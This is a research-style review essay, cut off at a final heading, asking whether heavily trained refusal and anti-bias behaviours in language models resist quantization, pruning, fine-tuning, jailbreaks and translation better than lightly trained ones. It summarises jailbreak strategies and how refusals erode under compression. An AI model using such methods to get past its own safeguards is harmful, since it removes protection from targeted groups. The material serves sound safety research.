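# Whether heavily trained safety behaviours survive perturbation better than lightly trained ones

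## What is being asked about trained behaviours and their categories

Large language models first learn to predict text. Companies that release them as assistants then train them further to be useful and avoid harm, which includes refusing hateful or dangerous requests. This training does not protect every target equally. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 hostile requests from an existing dataset by varying the target across 41 groups. In their opening example, a model refuses to produce stereotypes about Mexican people but lists stereotypes about French people.

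Nobody had altered that model. In practice, people compress and retrain models after release, attack them with devious prompts, and use them in languages that the developers had less in mind. If a model had more training against hostility towards one group than towards another, its refusals to attack the first group might also hold up better under these conditions. Khorramrouz and Levy cannot settle this, because they altered no model and did not examine the training data behind the difference they found.

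### How training produces refusal and restraint

After pretraining, the long first stage of learning from raw text, a model only continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025) shows this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

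Alignment training follows pretraining and teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example answer more likely. The example answer to a request for malware is a refusal.

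Preference training comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these pairs to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards a given text token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

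For safety, the better answer in a pair is typically a refusal and the worse one an answer that complies. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, compares refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote itself when given a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). The developers chose the model's own refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, samples three answers to each harmful prompt and forms a pair when the model has produced both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer. A prompt that the model refuses every time yields no pair, so a low count of pairs may sometimes mean that a behaviour was already secure.

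The first of two behaviours is refusal of harmful requests, which studies define differently. Khorramrouz and Levy distinguish full refusal, compliance, and partial refusal, where the model does what the user wants but adds a disclaimer or an ethical remark. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) count this kind of mixed answer as a successful attack.

The other behaviour is declining to guess about a person from group membership. The user need not be malicious, but the facts supplied don't answer the question. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) formally describes an unbiased model as one that gives refusal or uncertainty a higher probability than a biased answer when a prompt invites bias and a safe response is possible. Brito and colleagues point out that a model may pick the unprejudiced option in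 a multiple-choice test and still write abuse on instruction. Developers therefore test the two behaviours separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, has one set of tests for harmful requests and another for bias in question answering.

### What an ambiguous BBQ item looks like

That second kind of test often uses BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), which Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote by hand. An invented item in its style is "A 24-year-old and a 71-year-old both brought their cars to the garage on Monday. Who had scraped the gatepost?" The options are the 24-year-old, the 71-year-old and "cannot be determined". Nothing in the text shows who did it, so the last option is right, and a model that picks the 71-year-old has relied on a stereotype about older drivers.

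Each ambiguous item has a disambiguated partner, which adds a sentence identifying the driver. Each also has a reversed question, such as who had driven in without a scratch. The reversed question helps distinguish a model that associates old age with bad driving from one that favours the phrase "the 71-year-old" whatever the question. The full benchmark has 58,492 examples from 325 templates, covering nine kinds of bias, including age, disability, religion and race, and two combinations, such as race with gender.

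Accuracy on ambiguous items is the rate at which a model declines to guess. Parrish and colleagues add a bias score for the direction of its wrong answers:

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name someone − 1)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 ambiguous items right, and 30 of its 40 wrong answers follow the stereotype. The second bracket is then 0.5, and the bias score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A model that never guesses and a model that always guesses, picking between the two people at random, both score zero. A bias score near zero is therefore not enough by itself to show that the trained restraint is present.

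### Five ways to disturb a trained model

A perturbation, in what follows, is a change to the model or its input after alignment training. Three of the five alter the weights.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, mostly so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits, each block of weights can use only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to a nearby one. These changes are small but occur throughout the network.

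Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, usually those that some rule scores as least important. The model loses whatever they contributed. If the scores are based on ordinary text, pruning may remove weights that matter only for refusals.

Further fine-tuning resumes training on new examples, such as a company's customer-service records. Each update makes the model more likely to give the answers in those examples. Unless someone adds safety examples, nothing in the data reinforces the model's earlier refusals, and they can weaken without anyone intending it.

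An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, disguises or justifies a harmful request without changing the model's weights. Brito and colleagues use four strategies: they give the model a fictional role, encode the request in another format, break it into innocent-looking steps, or present hate speech as an exercise in logic.

Translating a request into another language also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Alignment training may have covered that language thinly, and the refusal then has to carry over through whatever representations the two languages share in the model. Translation can also change the harm itself. Brito and colleagues took their Portuguese material from a Portuguese collection because some American insults, such as the racist use of "watermelon", are not offensive when translated.

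### The claim under test

A category is either a demographic group that a prejudiced request or question targets, or a type of harm such as fraud or malware. A category's emphasis is how much alignment training it received. The claim is that categories with more emphasis lose less of the trained behaviour under the same perturbation. The level is the rate of the trained behaviour under the perturbation, and the loss is the drop from the unperturbed rate to that level. One reason to expect this is that more training may widen the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the answer a model gives and its strongest alternative.

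The claim that heavily trained categories lose less under perturbation is easy to confuse with the claims that they behave better before it and after it. Both of those can be true while the claim about loss is false. For example, a model might refuse 95% of hostile requests about group A, which training covered heavily, and 60% of those about group B, which it covered lightly. If the rates after quantization are 75% and 50%, group A is still better protected, but its refusal rate has fallen by 20 percentage points and group B's by only 10.

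Brito and colleagues compare defense rates across 16 minority groups, using the same jailbreak strategies for each. The defense rate is the share of adversarial prompts that a model handles safely. They have no matching rate for plain requests, so their comparison shows how safely models respond under attack but not how far the attacks reduced safety.

Loss can be measured in percentage points or as a fraction of the starting rate, and the two can rank categories differently. If one category falls from 90% to 72% and another from 30% to 21%, the first loses twice as many points (18 against 9) but a smaller fraction of its starting rate (a fifth against nearly a third). Neither is obviously the correct measure. Points reflect how many more failures users will meet, while fractions are closer to the idea of a behaviour wearing away. A finding is therefore more valuable if it holds on both.

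Emphasis is harder to measure than loss. The obvious measure is a category's share of the training data, which researchers can calculate when developers publish the data. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) does this for the open model Olmo 3, separating passages that merely mention a group from those that discuss its treatment or argue for its equality. Most developers don't publish their data, so researchers have to guess emphasis from proxies, such as how prominent a group is in American public debate.

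Counting examples also has limits, because it measures how often a topic came up in training, not what the model learned about it. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 90,000 safety prompts among the 2.27 million in the supervised data for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and about 12,000 among the 200,000 in the preference data. But whatever the prompt, the preference pairs contrast an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model. On a safety prompt, that contrast might be between refusal and compliance, or only between a good refusal and a clumsy one.

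### What else could produce the same pattern

Suppose a study does find that the emphasised categories lose least. Emphasis need not be the cause.

Pretraining is an obvious rival explanation. A model absorbs associations about every group before alignment begins, and some stereotypes may resurface more easily because they are much stronger in the raw text. Parrish and colleagues found that reliance on stereotypes varied by category even in question-answering models that predate the widespread use of preference training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) shows one way to isolate pretraining's influence. It takes versions of a small model that differ in their last stretch of pretraining and gives them identical supervised and preference training, so a difference in refusal between them cannot come from the alignment data.

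Some harms are also clearer than others. Nearly everyone recognises a request for a bomb recipe as harmful, while people disagree about a joke at the expense of a nationality. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) found that demographic groups differed in how they evaluated harm. Where raters agree, the training examples are consistent, and a model could learn a sturdy behaviour from few of them. Developers may well concentrate on the same clear cases, and a simple comparison could not then separate the effect of heavier training from the effect of clarity. Swapping one group for another in a fixed sentence does not solve this, because the same sentence may be a grave slander about one group and merely odd about another. Khorramrouz and Levy acknowledge that they did not measure how severity changes with the target.

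Differences in baseline rates can by themselves produce differences in loss. A category with a 5% refusal rate cannot lose more than five percentage points, however fragile its refusals are. In the BBQ results of Hua and colleagues, for example, the models gave the "unknown" option a probability close to zero before any quantization. They had almost no trained restraint to lose on these questions, so stability there would not be a sign of robustness. A category near 100% may have refusals that are too secure for a mild perturbation to change, or refusals that only narrowly prevail over compliance each time, and the baseline rate does not distinguish between the two.

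The wording and make-up of a benchmark can differ by category. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes refusal tests in which some groups appear more often in toxic prompts and others in harmless ones, so each group's raw refusal rate partly reflects its mix of prompts. BBQ has only 25 templates in most categories, so a few odd sentences can move a category's result. The label used for a group can also affect the result. Parrish and colleagues got different answers from one model for "Black" and "African American", although the two terms largely describe the same people.

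A single experiment could control for most of these rival explanations. Researchers would train copies of one pretrained model with more or less data on a chosen category, then apply the same perturbation and test prompts to every copy. Pretraining, the clarity of the harm and the wording would then be the same across copies. Researchers would still need to account for the baseline, since extra training on a category is likely to raise its unperturbed rate too. Few studies measure emphasis and robustness in the same model, let alone vary the emphasis on purpose, so most of the available evidence combines a count or guess about training data from one source with a robustness measurement from another.

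## How unequally alignment data cover groups and harms

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 language models, of which only the Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, had fully open training data. They counted how many of Olmo 3's safety examples concern gender, race or disability, then looked for a matching inequality in how models choose between job applicants. They did not compress, retrain or attack the models, so the study measures how much the safety data cover each group and how unperturbed models behave, but not robustness.

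### Three levels of counting

The version of Olmo 3 that answers without extended reasoning learned from 2,152,112 supervised examples, of which 110,295 (about 5%) are safety examples. These come from three public collections. *Olmo 3* lists 49,965 prompts from WildJailbreak, 49,373 from WildGuardMix and 10,957 from CoCoNot.

Wang and colleagues used language models to classify each safety example at three levels of strictness. At the loosest level, any reference to a group counts. At the middle level, the message must be about how others perceive, treat or evaluate people in the group, or how they should. At the strictest level, only conversations that argue for the group's equal standing count. A question about the gradient of wheelchair ramps would probably count only at the loosest level, while an answer defending disabled people's right to work would count at all three.

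At the loosest level, which includes mere mentions, disability appears in 4.6% of the safety examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. This puts disability about 10% below race and 21% below gender. It is 33% below race and 22% below gender at the middle level, and 40% and 34% below at the strictest. The gap with race widens as soon as mere mentions are excluded, but the gap with gender barely changes until the strictest level. These percentages also imply that race is more common than gender at both stricter levels, so the most emphasised group depends on how strictly one counts.

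The differences in mentions are small enough that classification errors could matter. Human annotators checked 300 random safety conversations and disagreed with the classifier about disability in five, an agreement rate of 98.3%. A classifier that always answered "no mention" would have agreed in about 95%. If all five errors ran in the same direction, the reported share would be off by 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the gap between disability and gender. That is a worst case, and similar errors for all three groups would partly cancel out in the comparison. The stricter counts look more reliable because annotators agreed with 99.0% and 98.7% of the labels they checked, and the gaps are larger.

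### What happened to job applicants

For the behavioural test, each model made 70,800 choices between two CVs, 400 for each of 177 US occupations. The two CVs came from different candidate profiles, so they differed in qualifications, and each stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The model answered "1" or "2", and a regression separated the effect of each demographic label on its choice from the effects of education, experience, grades and skills.

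The result for each group is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the rate at which models pick members of the group divided by the rate at which they pick otherwise identical candidates outside it. Zero means the label makes no difference, and +0.119 for women means models pick them 13% more often than otherwise identical men. Comparing ten pretrained models with their aligned counterparts shows how much alignment changed these ratios.

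| Measure | Gender (women) | Race (Black) | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Olmo 3 safety examples with a mention | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Log ratio, 9 pretrained models | +0.026 | +0.019 | −0.035 |
| Log ratio, 20 aligned models | +0.119 | +0.079 | −0.066 |
| Change due to alignment, 10 matched pairs | +0.101 | +0.077 | −0.053 |
| Internal shift in Olmo 3 32B, average over layers | +0.094 | +0.184 | +0.049 |
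| Internal shift in Olmo 3 32B, final layer | +0.267 | +0.440 | −0.083 |

In the matched pairs, alignment made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Part of this growth has little to do with groups, because all the weights in a regression of this kind tend to grow together when a model answers less randomly. The pretrained models' choices barely depended on the content of the CVs, and alignment also multiplied the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5.

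By the coefficients for the matched pairs, reporting a disability hurt a candidate's chances as much as lacking 1.6 years of education in the pretrained models, but only 0.9 years in the aligned ones. On the same scale, the advantage for women rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.3 years. Disabled applicants did lose more decisions because of their disability after alignment, which is what matters to them, but it would be a stretch to conclude that alignment had taught the models a stronger prejudice. Human employers also discriminate far more against disabled applicants, who received 41% fewer positive responses in the experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, against a penalty of 6% from the aligned models.

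Some of the asymmetry comes from how qualifications affect a model's selections. Alignment made the same general skills count for more when a candidate was female, Black or disabled. A candidate with average qualifications gained 0.140 in log odds of selection if female, 0.061 if Black and 0.037 if disabled. When a CV listed no work experience, and so gave no evidence of those skills, alignment introduced a penalty for all three groups, the largest being for disabled candidates.

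Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. They took pairs of candidates whose CVs both said male, White and not disabled, and changed one label on the first CV. At each layer, they measured how far this change pushed the internal state towards the answer "1", averaged over 1,770 pairs. They calculated the shift due to alignment by subtracting the pretrained model's value from the aligned model's. In Olmo 3 32B, the shifts were near zero for all three labels in the early layers and then diverged. The average for disability is still positive, so alignment moved disability in a less favourable direction than gender or race mainly in the later layers.

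### How far the counts explain the behaviour

Disability ranks last in the data, in the hiring decisions and in the internal shifts. The order of the other two groups depends on the measure. Women have the most mentions and the largest hiring advantage, while race leads on the stricter counts and in the internal shifts. With only three groups and three ways of counting, some count is likely to match some outcome by chance.

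The link is also correlational. Wang and colleagues varied whether a model had alignment training, which supports a causal claim about alignment as a whole, but they did not vary how much of that training concerned disability. Disability also came last in the layer measurements for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose alignment data they could not count. Those data may have the same imbalance, or the cause may lie elsewhere. The pretrained models already penalised disability slightly. The possible reasons Wang and colleagues discuss include the later legal protection of disabled Americans (1990, against 1964 for race and sex) and a norm that asks for accommodation as well as identical treatment. Either could have influenced web text, human judgements and safety examples alike.

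The counts also cover only supervised data. Olmo 3's preference data have 26,671 safety prompts among 259,922, or about 10%, twice the share in the supervised data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. They found several pairs whose preferred answer complies with an unsafe request. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's supervised data and then on the preference pairs, its safety score fell at the second stage. In one example, the model refuses and redirects the user before preference training, but afterwards follows the request and adds a few disclaimers.

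Olmo 3's results are less consistent. With preference training, the 32-billion-parameter version's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, while the 7-billion-parameter version's rose from 89.5 to 89.9. A category with many preference pairs could still end up with weaker refusals.

The hiring results raise another problem for the claim about robustness. A model that had learned to disregard gender and race would have log ratios near zero, but the aligned models were further from zero than the pretrained ones. If the heavier coverage of women and Black people had an effect here, it made the models favour those groups rather than become neutral. This favouritism might well survive compression, but it could still lead to a wrong answer on an ambiguous BBQ question, where the only correct response is to decline to guess.

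### Types of harm in public preference data

Wang and colleagues counted groups, while some public datasets label types of harm. BeaverTails uses 14 categories, including violence, discrimination and privacy, and the related PKU-SafeRLHF uses 19. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains that an answer in PKU-SafeRLHF counts as safe only if it carries no risk in any of the 19. Because the labels describe the answers, tallying them would show how often each kind of harmful answer occurs, but not how often a model learns to prefer a refusal over it.

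*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports counts for a smaller collection, the synthetic safety data released by the company Gretel. Its 1,183 test pairs include 280 on malicious use, 274 on information hazards, 243 on societal risks, 225 on system risks and 161 on discrimination. Malicious use thus has 1.7 times as many pairs as discrimination. Each pair sets a safe answer against an unsafe one, which makes these counts easier to interpret than most. The training portion could have a different mix, though.

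Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a much older and widely used collection, had no plan for which harms to cover. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, then chose between two answers. They had no guidelines on what counted as harm, so the coverage reflects what occurred to them. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sorted the provocations into ten clusters by similarity. Racist language, theft, drugs, violence and privacy each form a cluster, as do harmful pranks and prompts with no evident harm, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Among identity terms, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the data, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part.

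The audit also shows that the number of pairs in a category may be a poor measure of what they teach a model. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmless part. Only 11.8% properly refused or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed to understand or produced nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. These judgements are somewhat subjective. On 400 answers that the auditors labelled twice, agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even so, a category with a thousand pairs in this collection might contain little more than a hundred good refusals.

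Chehbouni and colleagues then came close to deliberately varying how heavily the training data covered identity groups. They trained three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, on the full data and on a version that excluded conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms. This removed only 4% of the training conversations. On a general test of unsafe prompts, refusals fell from 61% to 49% in GPT-2, from 44% to 39% in Pythia and from 63% to 59% in OPT.

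However, the trained behaviour was crude. After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of harmless prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". These refusal rates roughly follow how often the terms appear in the harmless and helpful parts of the data. For nearly all the terms, models trained without the identity-term conversations refused fewer harmless prompts. Much of the measured refusal may have been learned confusion, because the test counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and the models often apologised for not understanding the question. The experiment measured data and refusals in the same models, but it removed the conversations about all the groups together and included no perturbation.

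*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a more recent audit, checked the labels of 481 safety pairs by applying explicit rules to decide which answer should win. The rules gave a clear preference for 465 pairs, and in 65 of those (14%) it was the opposite of the original label. When a different language model judged the attributes of the prompts, 46 of the 465 new labels reversed, so the rule-based labels aren't definitive either. Most of the relabelled pairs favour a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal, and a smaller number favour a justified refusal over a harmful answer. A model trained on such "safety" data may therefore get more practice at complying than at refusing.

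### Guessing emphasis when the data are closed

Using public salience as a proxy for training emphasis assumes that developers train most on the groups that people discuss most. Research attention is similarly uneven. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a review of language model benchmarks, found that they covered gender more than sexual orientation. The proxy seems reasonable for disability, which comes last in Olmo 3's data and has low defense rates in the jailbreak tests of Brito and colleagues. But groups that people discuss more also appear more in pretraining text, so comparing groups by salience does not separate the effects of alignment from those of pretraining.

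Usage policies, which list the uses a developer forbids, such as fraud or weapons development, are another source of evidence. A harm on the list is more likely to feature in alignment training than one that is absent, but the list doesn't show how many training examples each harm received. If a developer enforces a prohibition with a separate filter, the model itself may have had little training on it.

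Anyone with access to a model can measure its refusal rates, but using them to infer how much training emphasis each group received makes the argument circular. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, for example, compares needless refusals and harmful compliance across prompts about race, religion, gender and disability, and finds gaps in protection that overall toxicity scores hide. These gaps are differences in behaviour and may not reflect differences in training. Suppose a closed model refuses hostile requests about Muslims more often than hostile requests about disabled people, and still does so after quantization. A researcher who infers from the first result that Muslims received more emphasis might take the second as evidence that emphasis protects a behaviour. But the researcher has only compared refusal rates before and after quantization, and a clearer harm or a stronger association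 from pretraining could have raised both.

Developers include examples in safety training that discourage needless refusals, so a low refusal rate for a group may reflect either little safety training or many examples of this kind.

In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) collected completions of openings such as "Women can" and "Men can" from 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 refused 11.52% of the openings about women and 0.59% of those about men. The gap could reflect far heavier safety training on hostility towards women, but it could also come from a general rule against sexual violence. In the earliest models, sexual violence was a recurrent topic, concentrated in the completions about women. If openings about women still lead GPT-5 towards such content more often, a general rule could produce the same gap without any training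 examples about women as a group. Wyer and colleagues observed outputs and not parameters, so they claim only that the distribution of the content changed and draw no conclusion about the training itself.

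## Why a strongly trained response should be harder to overturn

The usual explanation for why more training examples should make a refusal harder to overturn is based on the margin, which is an answer's lead over its strongest alternative. Training widens the margin, and a perturbation flips the answer only if it pushes the margin past zero. Categories that get more emphasis in training should therefore have wider margins and fewer flips. Any of these steps could fail, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

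### How training widens the margin

If a model refuses with a probability of 88% and complies with a probability of 12%, the margin is the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12, or about 2. If the probabilities are 73% and 27%, the margin is about 1.

DPO shows most plainly how preference training widens this gap. For each pair of answers, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(βw)

where w is how far the log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected answer has widened since training began, β is a constant that the developers choose, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as w grows, so each update tries to widen the gap. But the push from a pair is proportional to σ(−βw), which shrinks as training succeeds. With β at 0.1, it is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 once the gap has widened by 10, and 0.05 once it has widened by 30. Doubling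 a category's share of the data therefore need not double its margins.

The gap in this formula also covers whole answers. According to Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, refusal depends on a small set of directions in a model's internal activity, mostly in the earliest tokens of the answer. Training might make the later sentences of a refusal and a compliant answer far more distinct, and leave the choice of the opening words nearly as close as before. Preference training can certainly alter how sure a model is of an answer, and one experiment on social bias did so on purpose, but the number of pairs is only a rough guide to the margin that decides a refusal. (A separate theory, about further fine-tuning, ties resistance to the volume of training data and not to margins.)

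### From a margin to a flip rate

A perturbation makes the runner-up overtake the top answer when it raises the runner-up's score, relative to the top answer's, by more than the margin between them. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) states this condition for quantized models without assuming anything about how the rounding errors are distributed. It also states that the top answer is guaranteed to stay on top if every option's score moves by less than half the margin.

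Getting a probability out of this takes an assumption about the shifts. The simplest is that they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. An answer with margin m then flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Only the size of the margin relative to the noise matters.

Suppose every refusal in a heavily trained category has a margin of 2, and every refusal in a lightly trained one has a margin of 1.

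| Noise s | Flips, margin 2 | Flips, margin 1 | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.3 | about 720 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 30.9% | 40.1% | 9.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 42.1% | 46.0% | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The wider margin gives the largest advantage, in percentage points, at intermediate noise, when s is about 1.5. Under very mild noise, so few responses flip that a study with a few hundred prompts per category would find both categories intact. Under extreme noise, the choice between the two answers becomes nearly random, so the wider margin makes little difference. A study that finds no difference between categories may therefore have perturbed the model too little or too much.

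Flip rates in real models can pass the upper end of this table. They can exceed 50% because a model picks from thousands of tokens, not two. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies and counted how often the most likely next token changed. At 2 bits per weight, 94 to 100% of the choices changed, which leaves no room for one category to do better than another.

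### Points, ratios and log-odds

As the noise in the table doubles from 1 to 2, the ratio between the two flip rates falls from 7 to 1.9, while the gap in percentage points barely changes. Whether most of the protection seems lost or intact therefore depends on which measure is used.

The third option is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of refusal, which are the refusal rate divided by the compliance rate. A change in log-odds is the same size whether one counts refusals or failures. This isn't true of ratios, since a fall in refusals from 98% to 96% doubles the failures but removes only about a fiftieth of the refusals. The log-odds of refusal also equal the margin if a model chooses at random between two answers according to their probabilities. A perturbation that lowers every margin by 1 then lowers the log-odds by 1, wherever they started.

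That uniform shift shows how much the choice of measure can matter. If every prompt in one category draws a refusal 98% of the time and every prompt in another does so 70% of the time, lowering every margin by 1 reduces the rates to 94.7% and 46.2%. The first category loses far fewer percentage points (3 against 24), but its failure rate grows by a larger factor (2.6 against 1.8), and in log-odds the two fall equally. One could therefore report the same experiment as evidence for the claim, against it, or neither.

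Such disagreements occur in practice. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran language models as customer-service agents and counted how often they called a software tool that was not on their list. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised this rate from 19.5% to 38.3% in Gemma-4-31B and from 0.26% to 1.21% in Qwen-3.5-27B. Gemma's rate rose by far more percentage points (18.8 against 0.95), but Qwen's rose more in ratio (4.6 against 2.0) and in log-odds (1.5 against 0.9). Log-odds are better suited to judging which behaviour wore away faster, though at rates as low as Qwen's they depend on a small number of errors.

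### Flips that cancel out

All of these measures can be applied to the overall rate or to individual answers, and the results can differ a great deal. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized reward models and checked which of two answers each one scored higher. Quantizing a one-billion-parameter model to 4-bit weights reversed 119 of 2,985 preferences, but accuracy fell by only 0.03 points because 60 reversals introduced an error and 59 corrected one. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) found the same pattern in a 27-billion-parameter model that picks from fixed lists of options. Its 4-bit version lost a net six correct answers over 31,275 questions, even though 436 decisions got worse.

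The net figure can even rank two categories in the wrong order. Suppose a model receives 1,000 hostile requests about each of two groups, and refuses 950 about group A and 500 about group B. A perturbation flips 4% of the refusals about A and 20% of those about B, and it turns 20% of the compliant answers about either group into refusals. Group A loses 38 refusals and gains 10, a net loss of 28. Group B loses 100 and gains 100, so its total doesn't change. Only group A's refusal rate falls, even though its refusals were one-fifth as likely to flip.

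The smallest reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested behaved much like group A. Under one 4-bit method, it lost 133 of its roughly 2,613 correct preferences (5%) and corrected 71 of its roughly 372 wrong ones (19%). A correct preference was less likely to flip than a wrong one, but the model had seven times as many correct ones, so it lost more than it gained. A study of whether training makes refusals durable should therefore follow the requests that the model originally refused and count how many it still refuses. The net rate is still the right measure of how well a group is protected afterwards.

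A small number of decisions flip even when the weights stay the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted identical servers, changed the serving software and grouped requests differently, and each change flipped between 0 and 0.92% of decisions. Switching to 4-bit versions flipped 3.5 to 5.8% on the same 2,400 questions. Without a check like this, a half-point difference between two categories' flip rates is hard to interpret.

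### How well the noise formula predicts

Shewale and colleagues also tested the formula itself, using differences in reward score as the margins. They estimated the noise from half of the comparisons and used it to predict the flips in the other half. As the formula predicts, the flips were concentrated at small margins: across 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, 89 to 100% of them had margins smaller than two units of noise. However, the formula predicted too many flips every time, typically by 20 to 45%.

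The formula Φ(−m/s) did worse for language models that write a verdict of "A" or "B", a task closer to a chat model's decision about whether to refuse. It predicted too few flips in two of six settings, and in the worst it predicted a flip rate of 23.6% when the actual rate was 37.6%. These models changed some verdicts whose margins were three to five times the noise, which would be very rare if the noise were normally distributed. If refusals behave the same way, a wide margin protects them less than the formula predicts.

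Model size also matters. Within one family of reward models, the share of decisions within two units of noise fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. Comparing a heavily trained category in a small model with a lightly trained one in a large model would mix the effect of size with the effect of training emphasis.

### When margins shrink or shift

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, proposed that quantization changes margins in a more orderly way:

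m′ = cm + b

Here m′ is the margin afterwards, c is a factor usually below one, and b is a constant. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that the fitted line predicts flip rates across 16 language models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point.

Shrinkage alone cannot flip a response, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. A flip requires a negative b or scatter around the line. If the scatter is normal with standard deviation s, the flip probability is Φ(−(cm + b)/s). Shrinkage therefore makes flips more likely for a given s, and a negative b lowers every margin by the same amount, so the smallest margins flip first.

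Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the line on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a question with several options and gives each a probability. They fitted the line on half of 1,494 synthetic questions and used it to predict the flips in the other half. The slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so rounding hardly shrank the margins. From 8 bits to 3 bits, the intercept b fell from −0.02 to −1.23 and the scatter grew from 0.14 to 2.47. The line still predicted flip rates to within 1.3 points, so the replication supports the linear form but not the shrinkage.

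If we put these fitted values into the formula and assume normally distributed scatter, answers with margins of 2 and 1 would both survive 8-bit rounding. At 4 bits, answers with a margin of 2 would flip 11% of the time and those with a margin of 1 would flip 33% of the time. At 3 bits, the rates would be 39% and 54%. From 4 bits to 3, the ratio between the flip rates falls from 3 to 1.4 and the gap falls from 22 percentage points to 15, so the larger margin gives less protection, as in the invented example.

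The prediction was inaccurate when layers were deleted. Removing the top eight of 28 layers lowered the slope to 0.11, so margins shrank to about a ninth of their original size, but only 2.4% of the decisions flipped, compared with the 11.6% the line predicted. The options mostly kept their order even though the gaps between them had nearly closed. Margins measured before a perturbation are still useful here for ranking answers by how likely they are to flip, but a formula fitted to rounding may not work for every way of damaging a model.

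Khan and Tiwari come close to testing the claim about training directly, because they applied the same recipes to Laya before and after fine-tuning it for its task. Over 2,294 questions, 4-bit rounding with a separate scale for each group of 32 weights changed 15.0% of the original model's decisions and 11.0 to 12.6% of the decisions made by three fine-tuned versions. A much cruder 4-bit method, with one scale for a whole weight matrix, changed 72.8% of the original's decisions and 73.8 to 74.9% of the fine-tuned versions'. Training helped under moderate damage but not under extreme damage, as the margin account predicts. However, the fine-tuning was for a classification task rather than alignment, and the comparison pools all the questions instead of separating categories that received more emphasis in training from those that received less.

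### Which decisions proved most fragile

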